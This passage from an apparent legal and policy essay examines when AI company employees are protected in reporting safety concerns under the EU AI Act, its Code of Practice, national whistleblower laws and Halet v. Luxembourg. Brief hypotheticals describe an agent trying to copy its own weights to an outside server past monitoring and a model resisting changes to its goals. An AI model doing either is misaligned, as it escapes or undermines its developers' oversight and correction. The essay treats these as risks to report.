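If her company has signed the Code, she may find a weakness in the calculation, because signatories must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their estimates. If the company's limit is 2% and its own analysts put the risk between 0.5% and 4%, relying on the 1% figure leaves no margin in case the 4% estimate is right. She could report that the company did not properly assess whether the risk was acceptable. If the range were 0.5% to 1.5%, she would be disagreeing with the limit itself, and the Directive probably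 would not protect her.

An employee who thinks that development is too fast has an even harder case, since nothing in the Act limits its speed. But signatories must estimate in their Frameworks when a model will exceed the highest risk level that their models have reached so far. If the Framework gives 2029 and the research team internally forecasts spring 2027, the employee can report that discrepancy as well as her opinion. She would still have to explain why the wrong date undermined the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, for example because the company had postponed the safeguards until 2028.

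Similarly, whether understaffing on a safety team points to an infringement depends on what the shortage prevented. A report that the team has four people and needs ten is a complaint about management, but it may describe an infringement if it adds that the shortage left nobody to check the cyber test results before release.

### Broken promises

Companies have made many public safety promises, including to pause if their models become too dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy can clearly pose a risk even if it violates no law.

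A company that openly drops a promise to pause does not infringe the AI Act, because the Act never required the promise. If the company has signed the Code, it is still committed to proceeding with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. But the company decides what is acceptable, so this commitment may be much weaker than a promise to stop at a particular test score.

A secretly broken promise is easier to report. Suppose a company sells chatbot subscriptions to the public and advertises that it never releases a model until outside experts have approved it, then releases one they rejected. This may be a misleading practice under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which covers false information about the extent of a trader's commitments. The directive also covers a trader that advertises its adherence to a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable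 commitment in it.

The employee could then rely on the Directive's older coverage of consumer law if the promise was likely to affect people's decision to buy. That is plausible if the promise appears on the subscription page, and much less so if it is on page 30 of a policy document that few customers have read.

Under American laws that protect reports of danger, protection depends on how serious and likely the risk is, according to LawAI, and not on whether the company kept its promise. A problem with basing protection only on broken promises is that companies could leave staff with less to report by promising less in their voluntary policies.

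### Near misses

A company does not have to report a near miss as a serious incident, but it may have to act on one. An example of a near miss is an agent that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and fails only because the server is offline.

Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason for a company to reassess its Framework and update the Model Report it sent to the AI Office. A near miss involving another developer's similar model may also oblige the company to reconsider its safeguards. In either case, the event must materially undermine the company's explanation of why its risks are acceptable.

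In the example, the company might state in its report that its monitoring would stop any attempt to copy the weights. The attempt got past the monitoring, so the report is no longer accurate. If the company leaves both the report and the monitoring unchanged for three months, an employee can reasonably argue that it is not mitigating the risk. If the monitoring had stopped the attempt as planned, the event would have been evidence that the safeguards work.

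### The welfare of AI systems

Some people worry that AI systems might be able to suffer, now or soon. An employee might think her company is running experiments that would be cruel if the model had feelings, and that nobody is investigating whether it does. The AI Act imposes no duty to protect AI systems for their own sake, and its definition of systemic risk does not mention their welfare.

She has one small argument under the Code, which lists risks to "non-human welfare" among the examples that signatories draw upon when they identify possible risks. The Code does not define the term, which could simply mean animals. If her company never considered non-human welfare, she could say that it skipped part of the process. But even on a generous reading, the company would only have departed from a voluntary code, and she would struggle to connect that to Article 55, because a systemic risk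 must also have a significant impact on the EU market.

If the employee sees the model's resistance to attempts to change its goals as a sign of distress, she may be able to use the same evidence to report that the company ignored a possible loss of control. The Code treats such resistance, when harmful, as a source of systemic risk.

### National laws that protect reports of danger

The Directive sets a minimum, and some member states go further. An employee with a concern from the "outside" rows may still be protected, depending on where she works.

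France has the broadest of these rules. The Sapin II law protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, even if no one has broken the law. A 2022 amendment removed the requirement that the threat or harm be serious. The person must act in good faith and without direct financial compensation. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people surely threatens the general interest, so an engineer in Paris could probably report the release in the earlier example. A complaint that the company develops AI too fast is less certain to qualify, and she would do better to explain what the speed endangers.

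She could take her report to the Défenseur des droits, an independent authority. According to Koivula and Koch, it redirects complaints outside its areas to the right body. French law also allows reports to EU bodies competent to receive information on breaches under the Directive. The AI Office should count as one, but the company could object that her report is not about a breach. French law also does not protect the disclosure of defence secrets.

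Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers information that tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". An employer could argue that a 1% risk is not "likely". The employee can reasonably reply that the law requires danger to be likely, not harm. People who live next to a badly built dam are in danger even if it will probably hold. The law also presumes that her disclosure qualifies until someone proves otherwise.

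The Irish law excludes matters that it is the worker's or employer's function to detect, unless they involve an act or omission by the employer. So a safety tester's finding that a model can help make explosives may not qualify for protection on its own, because detecting such capabilities is her job. The company's decision to release the model anyway is an act by the employer, so she should include it in the report.

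Irish employees who want to report a danger that breaches no EU law are probably safer going to their employer or the Protected Disclosures Commissioner than straight to the AI Office. Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland had not yet designated a "prescribed person" (a regulator that can receive disclosures) for AI.

Dutch law covers dangers to public health and to people's safety if the public interest is at stake. It also covers breaches of internal rules that contain a concrete obligation and that the employer adopted under a statutory rule. A Framework that a company wrote to comply with Article 55 might qualify, which would help an employee reporting that the company broke its own safety rules.

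Germany's whistleblower law has no general category for danger. An employee in Munich who reports the 1% risk would have to rely on general employment law and her right to freedom of expression.

### What does Halet v. Luxembourg add?

That right comes from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case on whistleblowers is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 and ordered him to pay PwC a symbolic €1, as the law firm De Bandt recounts.

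He had not revealed anything illegal, which makes the case important for people with AI safety concerns. A chamber of the Court ruled against him in 2021. It accepted that his disclosure was in the public interest but said the documents did not provide essential, new and previously unknown information, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The Grand Chamber reversed this by 12 votes to 5. It held that the documents had made an essential contribution to an existing debate, and that the Luxembourg courts had considered only the harm to the employer.

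The Court applied six criteria, which Voorhoof (2023) traces to its 2008 judgment in *Guja v. Moldova*:

- whether the person had other effective channels for the disclosure
- whether the information was authentic
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how much public interest there was in the information
- how much harm the disclosure caused
- how severe the punishment was

The most important change in *Halet* is to what counts as being in the public interest. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that this can include legal but "reprehensible" conduct, as well as unlawful conduct. It can also include information about how public authorities function that sparks a public debate. Media Defence, a group that supports journalists in court, regards this as an expansion of the concept. The Court gives most weight to unlawful acts, less to reprehensible ones, and least to information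 that only contributes to a debate. It accepted that information about private companies can sometimes qualify.

An earlier section described an engineer who thought her company should not release a model, even though it had passed every biology test her team had planned. Suppose she sends the results confidentially to the AI Office and the company dismisses her. She would do well on most of the criteria, because she used a responsible channel, the results are authentic, the report did little harm, and dismissal is a severe penalty. It is harder to say whether the company's conduct was reprehensible or just a decision she disagreed with. If she had given a newspaper the method for getting pathogen recipes out of the model, the harm could easily have outweighed the public interest.

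An engineer who wants the company to slow down has a weaker claim, because people can disagree about the right speed without anyone behaving badly. Someone who reports possible cruelty to AI systems would be asking the Court to call conduct reprehensible when nobody knows whether those systems can be harmed. Either claim could succeed, but neither is strong enough to justify risking a job.

Article 10 also gives much less practical help than the Directive. It binds states, not companies, so an employee has to argue that a national court failed to protect her. That argument succeeded in *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), where a nurse in Berlin lost her job after she filed a criminal complaint about dangerous understaffing at a home for the elderly. The German courts upheld the dismissal, but the European Court found that they had violated her freedom of expression.

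But she would have to go through the national courts first, and *Halet* ended more than ten years of litigation (EU Law Analysis, 2023). The Convention has no equivalent of the Directive's detailed rules on the burden of proof. Its six criteria also require a court to balance several interests after the event, so she cannot know in advance how much weight the court will give each one. The court will consider an employee's duty of confidentiality, among other things.

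The Convention covers some people whom the Directive does not. The United Kingdom and Switzerland are both parties, so engineers in London and Zurich can rely on Article 10, but an engineer in San Francisco cannot rely on it against an American employer.

### Should protection depend on danger or on a breach?

Many people who work on AI whistleblowing think protection should depend on how dangerous the reported problem is. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide mainly for American legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend protecting reports of dangers to public safety, health and national security, however the harm might occur. They argue that employees cannot report a violation when there is no law to violate. As evidence that insiders are effective, they say that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures show that employees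 see things auditors miss, but they don't show how well employees would judge lawful dangers, because fraud is illegal.

LawAI gives a more persuasive example. Internal tests show that a model is extremely effective at helping people make biological weapons once its safeguards are bypassed, and the company releases it anyway. An employee who reports this to the government through the proper channel should clearly be protected, but California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if the company had violated a law or regulation. She would have a better chance of protection in the EU, because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate the risk. She would lose that advantage if the model was below the systemic-risk class or not on sale in the EU.

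Some American laws already follow this approach. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses similar words. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* supports the bill because many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal.

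California's 2025 AI law sets a more precise threshold. According to Ganz and Koch, it covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law might therefore protect an employee in San Francisco who reported the 1% risk of 10,000 deaths to the state's attorney general, if the harm would occur in one of the ways the law lists. The Directive would not protect a colleague in Munich who reported the same facts.

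One argument for tying protection to the law is predictability, since an employee can look up Article 55 and a company can tell its managers what it requires. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove for advanced AI, because experts disagree about the risks and when they might arise. A law based on danger could therefore fail to protect the people it was meant for. The wording of such a law can also create obstacles. AIWI wants Congress to remove the federal bill's condition that the company failed to respond appropriately, since the employee might have to prove both the danger and the poor response.

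The same work on a centralised project mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This solves the problem of proof but covers a very wide range of disclosures. For example, someone who believes her company's speed is the main danger could leak its research plans to a newspaper and say that the resulting delay made a catastrophe less likely.

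The other main argument for a narrow law is the need to protect secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employees and have them bring the rival's model weights and algorithms. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. These are strong objections to protecting leaks to the public or to competitors, but much weaker objections to protecting confidential reports to a regulator. LawAI suggests that an official reporting channel would address some of the industry's concerns.

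The European Commission can evaluate a frontier model and request mitigation measures without first finding an infringement. An employee's warning about a dangerous model could therefore be useful to the AI Office even if nobody has broken the law.

The EU could make a fairly modest change to the law by protecting anyone who tells the AI Office in confidence about a systemic risk that she has reasonable grounds to believe is real, while still requiring a breach for public disclosures. The AI Office must already respect trade secrets, and it already invites reports about dangers through its reporting tool. Companies would have to accept that staff may share some lawful secrets with a regulator, and the AI Office would receive more reports that turn out to be scientific disagreements. An engineer who thinks her company's safety tests are too weak would no longer have to work out whether the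 company has broken Article 55 before she could safely report her concern.
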